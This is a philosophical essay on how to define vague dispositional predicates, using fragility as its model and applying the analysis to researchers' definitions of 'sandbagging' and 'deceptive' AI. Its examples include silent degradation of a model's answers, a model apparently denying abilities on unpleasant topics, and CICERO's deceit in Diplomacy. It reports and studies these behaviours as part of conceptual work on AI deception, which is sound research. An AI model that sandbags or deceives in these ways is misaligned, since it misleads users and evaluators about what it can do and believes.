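# Determinate definitions of dispositional predicates such as "deceptive" and "sandbagging"

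## Semantic indeterminacy and dispositional predicates

A dispositional predicate describes how a thing would or could behave, whether or not it is behaving that way now. Examples include "fragile", "soluble" and "poisonous", as well as "deceptive" and "sandbagging" as researchers apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A word is semantically indeterminate when it could have several precise meanings and nothing settles which one it has. Many dispositional predicates seem to be indeterminate in this way. Anyone who has to define one, or judge a definition of one, needs to know whether a correct definition exists.

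To sandbag is, roughly, to perform below one's ability on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it would use a classifier (a program that sorts incoming requests) to detect people using its model Claude Fable to develop frontier language models, against the terms of service. When the classifier detected such a request, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse, for instance by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. After a public outcry, the company switched to openly handing these requests to another model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the original arrangement "sandbagging".

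Suppose a tester had given Fable a set of language-model engineering problems under the original policy, and the score had dropped. One colleague says that Fable sandbagged, because it did worse than it could have and gave no sign of holding back. Another says that it did not, because it tried as hard as its handicap allowed and only the company wanted a bad score. The two disagree even though they have the same facts, having both read the transcripts and knowing how the classifier works and what the score would have been without it.

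### Three reasons a question stays open

A question can stay open because somebody lacks a fact, because nobody has specified the context, or because the meaning of the word does not settle it. The third case is semantic indeterminacy, and it is worth ruling out the other two first.

Disagreements about whether a model is sandbagging usually come from missing facts. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* reports asking an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whether it could draw various things using text characters. Sonnet said it could draw a cat, a mango or two friends, but when asked about a bomb, death or tear gas, it denied being able to draw at all. In about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects tested, it claimed the ability for the pleasant subject and denied it for the unpleasant one, and no pair went the other way. *Won't vs. Can't* describes sandbagging as *intentionally*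 downplaying or denying one's capabilities, but makes no strong claim about why Sonnet behaved as it did. Two people could accept that description and still disagree about whether Sonnet was sandbagging, because neither knows what produced the denials. Better evidence about the model might settle the disagreement.

Philosophers call a case like this a relative borderline case, because it is unclear relative to some means of finding out. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves doubt she can consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter, and we would then suspect that the unclarity comes from the concept of obesity. From here on, "borderline case" without qualification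 means an absolute borderline case, a thing to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when everyone knows the relevant facts.

Specifying the context may resolve part of the two colleagues' disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. "Fable" might mean the trained network or the whole service that customers use, including the classifier. The network may have done its best while the service did worse than it could, so the colleagues should say which they mean. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, shows how some indeterminacy can remain even when the context is specified. He imagines a chemist and an assistant in front of a row of test tubes, the tallest 25 cm high and the shortest 10 cm. If the chemist says that "the tall test tube" contains hydrofluoric acid, the assistant knows which one to avoid. If the chemist instead says that "some of the tall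 test tubes" contain it, the row and the purpose are the same. They narrow the meaning of "tall" considerably, but they don't determine whether a 21 cm tube counts.

Even if the colleagues agree that they are talking about the whole service, it may be unclear whether sandbagging requires the thing that underperforms to intend to do so, or whether it is enough that a developer intended the poor performance and built it in. If the way people use "sandbagging" doesn't settle this, further study of Fable won't either. An old riddle raises the same problem by asking whether you have decapitated a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. Someone who watched it happen would be no better placed to answer, because removing a head had always left the person headless before. Charles Sanders Peirce explained this kind of uncertainty in a 1902 dictionary entry. He wrote that it arises because the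 speaker's own habits of language were indeterminate, not because the interpreter is ignorant of something.

It is easy to conclude too early that a word's meaning is indeterminate. The question "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" seems to have no answer, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. The philosopher Israel Scheffler rejected every attribution of semantic indeterminacy as defeatism. That seems too strong, but such attributions do need support.

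Epistemicists hold that ignorance explains every borderline case, so "rich" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. Hartry Field argues against them in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Even if we knew all about the income, assets, debts and economy of Joe, a moderately wealthy man, the epistemicist must say that a further fact about whether he is rich would remain hidden from us. Field finds this impossible to believe. He notes that science has long distinguished facts that nobody can verify from questions that have no factual answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify, and physicists have taken that to be a real disagreement.

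### Ambiguity and generality

Ambiguity and generality can look like indeterminacy, but they are different. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has one meaning to do with money and another to do with rivers. As Nolan (2018) observes in *Lewis on Williamson*, a speaker who says "I went to the bank to withdraw some cash" has picked one of these meanings. Nobody objects that the remark is untrue on the other. "Animal" is general because it covers different kinds of creature, such as cats and herons. If you hear that there is an animal in the garden, you do not know which kind it is, but the word definitely applies to cats.

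Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, used three invented words for numbers to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, generality and undecidability. A number is "nice-one" if it is greater than 15 and not "nice-one" if it is less than 13. The word is vague because it has too little meaning to settle the cases of 13, 14 and 15. "Nice-two" is ambiguous because it has too much meaning, with two separate definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". "Nice-three" means simply "greater than 15". It is highly general, since it applies to infinitely many numbers, but it has an exact boundary. Fine adds that we might never be able to decide whether infinitely many twin primes are nice-three, but this would be a limit on our knowledge of numbers rather than a defect in the word.

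In practice, we can tell ambiguity from vagueness by whether a speaker should stay confident in an assertion after learning about the feature. Someone who says that all bachelors are men will go on saying it after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. Someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy should become less confident after learning that it is a borderline case. Similarly, the colleague who accuses Fable of sandbagging can stand by the accusation after learning that "sandbagging" can also mean protecting a riverbank with sandbags, but both colleagues should hedge if they learn that Fable is a borderline case of sandbagging.

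### Candidate meanings

The usual way to describe an unsettled meaning is to list the word's candidate meanings, which are the precise properties that the word could reasonably be taken to express. For "bald", Smith (2007), in *Vague Singulars, Semantic Indecision, and the Metaphysics of Persons*, lists properties of the form "has *n* or fewer hairs on one's head", each with a different number for *n*. Smith admits that this list is rough, because baldness also depends on how long and thick the hairs are and where they grow.

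A precisification is a candidate meaning that makes a vague word more precise without changing its clear cases. In Fine's illustration, Yul Brynner is clearly bald, Mick Jagger is clearly not, and a man named Herbert is a borderline case. A cut-off just above Herbert's hair count makes him bald and one just below it makes him not bald, and both are precisifications. A cut-off high enough to make Jagger bald is not a precisification, because it changes a clear case. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cut-offs is itself somewhat unclear.

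"Bald" is easy to think about because hair counts lie along a line, but this also makes it a slightly misleading model for other words. Field's example of "heavier than" better fits the dispute about Fable. Before Newton, people used the phrase without distinguishing mass from weight. Near the surface of the earth the two go together almost perfectly, so hardly anything in their usage favoured either reading. If a rock on the moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on earth, there seems to be no fact of the matter about whether it is heavier in their sense. (If it had more of both, it would plainly be heavier.) "Sandbagging" looks similar. In a pool hall, the player who misses the shots is normally also the person who means to miss them. Fable's classifier separated those two roles, and people who had learned the word from pool players had never needed to decide which role mattered.

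Often this indeterminacy does no harm. In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) has someone remark that a famous architect designed Fred's house. The speaker never thought about whether "house" includes the attached garage, and no convention settles it, but the remark is true either way. Similarly, both colleagues can report that Fable scored lower than it would have without the intervention, and that Anthropic arranged this. The indeterminacy causes trouble only when someone must decide whether the disputed word applies, for example because a rule forbids deploying systems that sandbag.

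### What a word means, and what makes it mean that

Semantics covers what a word such as "sandbagging" means, while metasemantics is the study of the facts that give words their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist can record which actions a community counts as rude, or can ask how a community comes to have one set of rules rather than another. Even a complete record of the rules would not explain how the community comes to have them.

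Semantic indeterminacy leaves a gap in a word's semantics because the metasemantic facts, those that give the word its meaning, do not single out one candidate. If only speakers' usage determines meaning, candidates that fit usage equally well remain tied, but if something else also helps determine meaning, it might break the tie. The philosopher Theodore Sider, for instance, tests candidates both by how well they fit usage and by their naturalness, meaning how far a property marks a real division in the world. So two people can agree about everything that speakers do with a word and still disagree about whether its meaning is determinate.

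### Dispositions

Dispositional predicates are open to these problems in more ways than "bald" is. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Striking is the stimulus, which triggers the disposition, and breaking is the manifestation, which shows it. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general claim that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Even a complete record of what an object has done may therefore not settle what it is disposed to do.

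In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to introduce dispositional predicates through observable behaviour. His rule for "soluble" was that if something is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule determines whether a sugar lump dropped into tea is soluble, but not whether a lump left in the bowl is. Carnap accepted this gap. Most later philosophers did not, and appealed instead to what the lump would do if it were put into water.

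The word "fragile" doesn't specify the circumstances that trigger fragility (its stimulus) or what a fragile thing does in them (its manifestation). Shattering is surely a manifestation of fragility and cracking probably is, but splintering and the collapse of a house of cards are less clear. Striking is a stimulus, but it is hard to say whether twisting or shaking is. Each combination of stimulus and manifestation yields another candidate meaning. With "sandbagging", the stimulus might be any test, a test of dangerous abilities, or the system's noticing that it is being tested. The manifestation might be a low score, a low score that somebody intended, or a false statement about what the system can do. Even the charge that a system sandbagged on one particular afternoon is partly about unrealised behaviour, because it depends on a comparison with what the system could have done.

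### Where these ideas come from

In the second volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903), Gottlob Frege demanded that a definition determine for every object whether it falls under the concept. He compared a concept to an area on a plane and held that an area whose edge fades into the background is not really an area. He also condemned the mathematicians' habit of defining a sign for positive whole numbers, proving theorems with it, and extending the definition later. Carnap's rule for "soluble" is incomplete in the same way. As MacFarlane points out, Frege's requirement keeps logic from applying even to the inference from "Telly Savalas was a bald actor" to "Telly Savalas was bald". Fine's 1975 paper supplied a formal theory that lets logic apply to vague sentences, on which such a sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise. David Lewis summarized the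 underlying picture in 1986, in a passage that Smith quotes, as "Vagueness is semantic indecision." There are many stretches of land that "the outback" might name, and nobody has tried to enforce a choice among them. This picture is compatible with more than one logic. Lewis is often read as sharing Fine's theory, but Nolan shows from a letter of 1999 that by then Lewis did not equate truth with truth on every precisification.

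### The order of work

Someone defining "sandbagging" can list the candidate meanings, specifying the stimulus and manifestation for each, and then rank them by how well they fit what speakers say and by whatever else helps to fix meaning. If one candidate ranks highest, it is the word's meaning, and a definition can state it. If several tie for first, the definer may keep the word as it is and assert only what holds on all of them, or may stipulate one. Stipulating a meaning is legitimate, but it differs from discovering one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. A speaker who openly adopts that cut-off for a special purpose has departed from ordinary usage and need not defend it as what "child" meant all along.

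## Listing what a dispositional predicate could mean

Philosophers have proposed many analyses of "fragile" and similar words, and each analysis leaves some choices open. Noting those choices is a practical way to list a word's candidate meanings, and this section uses the analyses only for that. The defenders of rival analyses disagree, but that doesn't show that "fragile" is indeterminate, since one of the analyses might be right.

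Defining a dispositional predicate takes two steps. We first replace the everyday word with a phrase that names a manifestation and a stimulus, so that "poisonous" becomes "disposed to kill anyone who swallows it". We then say what it takes for a thing to be disposed to M when C, where M is the manifestation and C is the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dispositions "conventional" when they go by their everyday names and "canonical" when they go by the longer descriptions. The first step requires judgment even for "poisonous". Someone who calls arsenic poisonous usually means that it is poisonous to humans, but a vet might mean dogs. And perhaps the phrase should be "disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without an antidote".

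### The simple conditional analysis

The simplest proposal for the second step uses a counterfactual conditional, which is a statement about what would happen if something were the case:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C happened.

On this simple conditional analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted the analysis. Philosophers usually explain the conditional in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. The glass would break if someone struck it, on this account, if it breaks in all the closest worlds where someone strikes it, meaning the ones most like the actual world. (Which worlds are closest may itself be unsettled, and then the conditional is indeterminate too.)

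The analysis faces counterexamples that philosophers call finks, masks and mimics. A fink changes a thing's disposition just as the stimulus arrives. C. B. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, although it is dead now and seems to lack that disposition. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire go dead on contact, so the conditional is false even though the wire has the disposition.

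For anyone who finds this case too far-fetched to refute anything, Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit-breaker would do. If the manifestation is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute somebody, the breaker lets the current start but cuts it off before it has lasted that long. Lewis also imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a particular fragile glass. He has done nothing to it yet, but if anyone ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from being fragile. The glass would not break if struck, but it seems that it must be fragile, because it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, which are fragile.

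A mask blocks the process that leads to a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. Packing masks a glass's fragility, and an antidote masks a poison's toxicity. Masks are common, since people routinely pack fragile things. A mimic produces the manifestation in a thing that lacks the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam comes and tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. If someone struck the dish within his earshot, it would end up broken, but few people would call it fragile.

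Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen argue that a packed glass is *not* disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed to break only when struck without its packing, and that the matching conditional is true. Hájek (2020), in *Minkish dispositions*, argues that finks refute the conditional as an analysis of an everyday word such as "live" but not as an analysis of the phrase "disposed to M when C". On this view, a dead wire attached to an electro-fink is disposed to conduct when touched, because it is disposed to change when the machine acts on it.

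Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, object to this defence. If packing takes away a vase's disposition to break when struck, then two vases that are identical in themselves can have different dispositions because of their surroundings. No two vases have quite the same surroundings, so each vase would have its own set of dispositions, which they find absurd. Somebody could still use a word the way Choi and Gundersen describe. An insurer, for example, might care only about what would happen to the vase as it is now, packing included.

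Anyone defining a dispositional predicate has to decide what to hold fixed when imagining the stimulus. With Fable, the classifier is a mask if we hold fixed only the trained network, but not if we hold fixed the whole service.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis tried to keep a conditional analysis by holding fixed the property that underlies the disposition. When someone strikes an ordinary fragile glass and it breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, perhaps its molecular structure, together cause it to break. Lewis calls this property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. His analysis, slightly simplified, is that x is disposed to M when C if and only if x now has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and x's having B would together cause x to M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings.

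This deals with finks. The sorcerer would remove B from his glass, but the test is what would happen if the glass kept B, and then it would break. The dead wire has no suitable B to keep, so it isn't live. Lewis adds that B and the stimulus must be the complete cause of the manifestation as far as the thing's own intrinsic properties go. Otherwise a glass with only half of what it takes to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

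Lewis rejects holding fixed everything intrinsic to the glass. A glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same during a blow would not bend, compress or vibrate, and so would not break, which means that no glass would count as fragile. The definition still has to hold enough fixed to stop the sorcerer from interfering.

Lewis also insists that the basis must be intrinsic. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who messes with Willie will get hurt, but Lewis takes the disposition behind this to belong to the brother. Other words, such as "vulnerable", seem to work differently. Vetter (2014), in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, acknowledges Jennifer McKitrick's example of a city whose vulnerability to attack depends partly on the defences outside its borders and on where the enemy is. To define "vulnerable",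 then, we would have to hold some of the surroundings fixed.

Masks and mimics remain to be explained. A packed glass, for example, would keep its molecular structure if someone struck it, but still wouldn't break. Lewis thinks cases like this concern the first step, in which we choose the stimulus and manifestation for a particular word. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that antidotes mask this disposition, or we can include the absence of an antidote in the stimulus. He suspects the difference is only book-keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension with a principle Lewis had relied on, that identical things have the same dispositions. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, its dispositions differ from those of an identical unpacked glass.

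For mimics, Lewis suggests that a fragile thing must be disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, and the Hater's intervention is not such a process. He doesn't know whether it would be false or only misleading to call the styrofoam dish fragile. But he is clear that not every dispositional word has this requirement. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it mostly kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. So whether the manifestation has to come about in a particular way is a separate choice for each word.

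Another way to exclude interference is to add "under normal conditions" to the stimulus. This is convenient, but we then have to specify which conditions are normal. If they are just the conditions in which nothing stops the glass from breaking, the claim that it would break under normal conditions is trivially true.

### Why one conditional is not enough

A more careful response is to describe the stimulus in enough detail to exclude packing and sorcerers. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that this fails however much detail we add. In their example, "fragile" might mean disposed to break when dropped on Earth from one metre, through air of a given density, onto a surface of a given hardness. They then imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. The block survives almost anything, but if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the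 right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the definition happens to specify that drop, the block counts as fragile. Conversely, a delicate crystal glass that happens to survive the specified drop would not count as fragile, even though it would break in nearly any other.

Defining dispositions by conditionals also raises problems unrelated to interference. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false. Some dispositions also seem to have no particular stimulus. A loquacious person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so we have no stimulus condition to put in place of C.

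Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, shows that we can't solve the problem by choosing a single kind of stimulus, such as a blow, and setting a minimum force, because no minimum works for every fragile vase. Suppose that, in some context, a vase counts as fragile if the smallest blow that would break it is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 newtons. A vase called Ming breaks at 5 newtons or more, Meissen at 1 newton or more, and Amphora only at somewhat more than 5, so all three are fragile. If "fragile" means "would break if struck with at least 0.1 newtons", the definition is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons. If we raise the minimum to 10 newtons, the conditional is true of every fragile vase, but when Ming breaks at 8 newtons, the breaking no longer counts as a display of its fragility. A minimum of 5 newtons works for Ming, but Amphora can survive a blow of that strength,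 and Meissen's breaking at 2 newtons doesn't count as a display of fragility.

The trouble is that a conditional requires the thing to break in *all* of the closest worlds where the stimulus happens, and a fragile vase survives some blows. Manley and Wasserman therefore replace "all" with a proportion:

N is disposed to M when C if and only if, in some suitable proportion of C-cases, N would M.

A C-case is one specific way the stimulus could occur, such as a drop from a certain height onto a certain surface. The crystal glass is fragile because it breaks in nearly all drop-cases, whereas the concrete block breaks in very few. Finks, masks and mimics cause no special trouble, because most ways of dropping a glass don't involve protective packing or a sorcerer's intervention. One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. Context determines which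 proportion is suitable, and it need not be a majority. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

### What counts as a case

The formula doesn't determine how specific a case has to be. Vetter (2011) argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that each case must be a centred world, which is a whole possible world with the object and a time marked in it. The marking matters because the same plate may fall several times in one world, and each fall should count separately.

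To see why cases might need to be so specific, suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. The plate is surely fragile. But suppose a case is a *kind* of drop, such as a one-metre fall onto tile. Many possible worlds contain a drop of that kind, and the plate survives in some of the closest ones, so it isn't true that the plate *would* break in that case. The same holds for every other kind of drop, so the formula wrongly classifies the plate as not fragile. Real plates may be like this, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics give a falling plate a tiny chance of flying off sideways. If each case is instead a whole world, with its entire history, then the plate either breaks in it or doesn't, and it breaks in about 99% of them.

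We could keep the broader cases and ask whether the plate would *probably* break in each. We would then need two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be in a case and another for how many cases must meet the first. Vetter prefers the account with one threshold unless someone can show that the extra complexity explains something. She says this argument from simplicity only shifts the burden of proof, so the two-threshold version remains another candidate meaning.

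Treating cases as worlds also raises the question of how to count them. Manley and Wasserman object, in a later exchange that Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe, that the number of worlds with each outcome need not match the chances. Suppose an electron in a magnetic field is half as likely to curve upwards as not to. Counting gives the right proportion only if there are exactly two worlds where it doesn't curve upwards for each world where it does, and there is no reason to expect this. They would instead weight the worlds by the chance of each outcome. But weights could be based on something other than chance, so we have to decide what determines them.

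Vetter also notices how much the "suitable" proportion can vary. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of cases if they are all drops, but in perhaps less than 1% if they are situations of any kind, since it spends most of those sitting in a cupboard. Both percentages are rough guesses, but they show that we can't choose a threshold until we have chosen the range of circumstances. Because of this variation, she also doubts that "a suitable proportion" tells us much about what dispositional words have in common, since it could be almost anything between "at least one" and "all".

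### Dispositions as graded possibilities

Vetter's own view, the possibility view, defines a disposition by its manifestation alone, not by a stimulus as well. Fragility is just the disposition to break, and to have it is to be able to break easily. She cites dictionaries in support, which define "fragile" as liable to break and "soluble" as capable of being dissolved, without mentioning any conditional.

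A dispositional predicate describes what is possible given a thing's intrinsic make-up, whatever its actual surroundings. When we ask whether a vase is fragile, we hold fixed its molecular structure and any cracks it has, and vary its surroundings as much as possible. This is why the vase remains fragile after somebody packs it. The word "can" is more flexible. We might say that we packed the vase because it can easily break, or that we packed it so well that it can't.

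Vetter measures how easily a thing could break by the proportion of cases in which it breaks, so a higher proportion makes it more fragile. She rejects the alternative of measuring ease by how close the nearest world where the thing breaks is to some ideal, such as a perfectly normal course of events. On that measure, a concrete block could be more fragile than a champagne glass, because the one drop that breaks the block could be more ordinary than any drop that would break the glass. To be fragile without qualification, a thing must break in a proportion of cases above a threshold that depends on context, since the mere possibility of breaking would be too weak a requirement.

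The threshold differs between words. Anything that breaks even once was breakable, but it may not have been fragile, as with a steel bridge. So "breakable" requires only one case of breaking, while "fragile" requires at least a few. Vetter treats "robust" as roughly the opposite of "fragile", so a robust thing stays intact in most cases, and an unbreakable thing in all of them.

Some descriptions do seem to need a stimulus. Saying that John is disposed to sneeze when near flowers means more than saying that he is disposed to sneeze. Vetter replies that philosophers invented this use of "disposed to", so our intuitions about it may just reflect the theories we learned it from. She found 226 relevant uses of "disposed to" in a corpus of 425 million words of American English. Nearly all had a person or other agent as their subject, and the phrase often meant something like "willing to". None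 described a lasting tendency of an inanimate object, and only six involved an "if" or a "when".

This reply does not help with everyday words such as "claustrophobia" and "acrophobia". Both conditions manifest as anxiety, but enclosed spaces trigger one and heights trigger the other. Vetter answers by making the manifestations more complex, so that claustrophobia manifests as anxiety caused by an enclosed space. That seems fair, but someone who defines "claustrophobic" still has to choose a stimulus, now as part of the manifestation, by deciding which spaces and which causes count.

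Other candidates don't depend on the proportion of cases. Simona Aimar puts the degree into the manifestation, so that a fragile thing is one that could break-easily, where "easily" might mean under little stress. Friend and Kimpton-Nye show the appeal of this with "malleable". Any pressure deforms a thing slightly, so almost everything deforms whenever it is pressed. If one metal is twice as malleable as another, it deforms twice as much under the same pressure, and counting cases can't capture this difference. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, develop a suggestion of Quine's, on which a thing has a disposition if it belongs to a natural kind whose members show the manifestation. On this view, a drop of liquid is flammable because of the kind of liquid it is. Ryan Wasserman has objected that members of a kind can differ in their dispositions, since not every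 cat need be disposed to purr.

### The parameters left open

Most of these proposals differ in how they set the same five parameters. The table lists these parameters with some of the options for "fragile".

| Parameter | Options for "fragile" |
|---|---|
| Manifestation | Shattering only, or also cracking, splintering and collapsing; by any route, or only by a direct and standard one |
| Range of circumstances | Drops, blows, any sudden stress, or any situation at all |
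| Weights | Equal for every case, or greater for cases that are likelier, more normal or more important to the speaker |
| What is held fixed | The causal basis, the thing's whole make-up at the start, or also its packing and other surroundings |
| Required proportion | Some, a few, a third, most or all |

Given a choice for each, we can calculate a score. We take all the cases in the range, keeping fixed whatever we decided to hold fixed, and divide the total weight of the cases in which the thing shows the manifestation by the total weight of all the cases. The word applies to the thing if the score reaches the required proportion. (For "malleable" we could record how much the thing deforms in each case, instead of a yes or a no.)

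The simple conditional analysis is one setting of these parameters. It requires the manifestation in all the closest worlds where the stimulus happens, with the actual surroundings held fixed as far as possible. Lewis also holds the causal basis fixed and requires it to help cause the manifestation. Vetter's possibility view allows almost any situation, holds the thing's intrinsic make-up fixed, and requires the manifestation in only a small proportion of those situations.

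With only two options for each parameter, there are 32 combinations. Many can be ruled out because they misclassify clear cases. For example, if we include any situation at all and require breaking in 70% of cases, not even a champagne glass is fragile. Bricks would be fragile if we included only sledgehammer blows and set a low threshold. Changing one parameter may therefore require adjusting another to keep the clear cases classified correctly.

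The range can go wrong in less obvious ways. Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe a counterexample by Wildman that involves two venomous snakes. One evolved naturally, and humans engineered the other, so the engineered snake exists only in worlds that contain people. The natural snake may be more venomous to humans, but it exists in many worlds without people. If we count every world in which each snake exists, the engineered one might harm people in a larger proportion of its worlds and so be classed as more venomous. An obvious remedy is to count only worlds where people are within reach, which reintroduces something like a stimulus.

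### How weights can change an ordering

Weights are the hardest parameter to settle, partly because there are infinitely many possible cases. We can't work out a proportion by counting them, since an infinite set can be the same size as one of its own parts. Manley and Wasserman point out that we sometimes have a natural substitute for counting. On a line from 1 to 100 metres, there are infinitely many points both below and above the 2-metre mark, but a point picked at random is far more likely to lie above it. Here we can compare lengths instead of counting points, but it is less clear what we could compare for ways of dropping a glass.

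Vetter suggests taking a finite sample of cases that is as varied as possible, and supports this with an example about anger. Ann gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, and at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, and sometimes when they stare at her, tell her politely to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if the two get angry in about the same proportion of cases, we would call Betty more irascible, because so many different things can make her angry. Vetter accepts that there may be no single most varied sample. She thinks this does no harm if the different samples roughly agree wherever we have firm intuitions, and she quotes Manley and Wasserman's remark that "we would hardly need a single canonical measure".

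That is reasonable for champagne glasses and steel bridges, but other comparisons can depend on the measure. An invented example has two mugs, P and Q, and a sample of 100 drops, 50 warm and 50 cold. P breaks in 45 of the warm drops and 15 of the cold ones. Q breaks in 5 of the warm drops and 45 of the cold ones. The table gives their scores when all drops have equal weight and when each cold drop has three times the weight of a warm one.

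| Mug | Breaks in warm drops | Breaks in cold drops | Score with equal weights | Score with cold drops weighted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, P breaks in 60 cases out of 100 and Q in 50, so P is more fragile. If each cold drop has three times the weight of a warm one, the total weight is 50 + 150 = 200. P then scores (45 + 45) / 200 = 0.45 and Q scores (5 + 135) / 200 = 0.70, so Q is more fragile. Even a modest weighting changes the order, since Q is more fragile whenever a cold drop has more than 4/3 the weight of a warm one.

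Asking for a varied sample doesn't determine which weighting to use. One person might divide temperatures into a warm band and a cold band and take the same number of drops from each, which gives equal weights. Another might divide the cold drops into three bands (just below freezing, well below it and far below it) and take the same number from every band. If each mug behaves the same way in all three cold bands, this gives cold drops three times the weight of warm ones. Both people have tried to vary the circumstances, but they rank the mugs differently.

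Sometimes the context helps to choose a weighting. A company choosing mugs for a polar research station should weight cold drops heavily, so Q is the more fragile mug for its purposes. But if someone says that P is more fragile than Q with no particular use in mind, there may be no reason to favour either weighting. In that case "more fragile than" is indeterminate for these mugs. Vagueness can therefore affect how we rank things by fragility, as well as where we draw the line for counting as fragile. Even with a fixed cut-off, the weighting can change which mug counts as fragile. If the cut-off is a score of 0.55, only P is fragile on equal weights, and only Q is fragile when cold drops have triple weight.

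Other comparisons don't depend on these weights. Suppose a third mug, R, breaks in 48 of the warm drops and 46 of the cold ones. It breaks more often than both P and Q in each temperature group, so it is more fragile than either however we weight warm drops against cold.

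## How researchers define "deceptive" and "sandbagging"

Researchers have published many definitions of "deceptive" and "sandbagging" for AI systems, which differ mostly over what counts as the manifestation. Deception usually leaves someone with a false belief, and the definitions differ over whether the system must aim at that belief or need only produce such beliefs regularly. A sandbagging system scores lower than it could, and the definitions differ over what else sandbagging requires.

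### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Their definition also covers chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, and language models that repeat popular misconceptions because they learned to imitate human writing.

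In an appendix, Park and colleagues explain why their definition leaves out intention. Traditionally, a liar is defined as someone who says something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. People disagree about whether AI systems believe or intend anything, but the false beliefs these systems cause are easy to observe and look too regular to be a coincidence. Park and colleagues think this regularity is what matters for reducing risk. The "outcome" in their definition can be whatever the training rewarded, even if it is not the system's own goal.

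They also think that AI systems may well have beliefs and desires, because many philosophers take these to be dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's account, for example, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If so, a definition of "deceptive" that requires an intention to deceive contains further dispositional predicates, and inherits whatever is unsettled about them.

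The definition requires a *systematic* effect, so it suits tendencies better than single acts. A system that only ever told one calculated lie would not obviously count as deceptive.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Park and colleagues, also does without intention. It says that a system's signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver does something that benefits the system, or could benefit it.
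- The receiver's action is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with what the system itself believes.

The last condition has the strange consequence that the survey's definition can count a true statement as deceptive. Suppose a system wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, tells a driver that it is open, and gains from the driver's decision to cross. The driver's resulting belief is true, so the signal is not deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, which requires a false belief. The condition also refers to the system's beliefs, so the survey's definition still depends on a disputed mental state, although it avoids another.

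The survey distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes by looking for false signals that become more likely when they benefit the sender more, recur in similar situations, and change what the receiver believes and does. A chatbot that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made an error, even if the user is impressed. The survey calls it deception if the chatbot reliably invents references when doing so wins trust.

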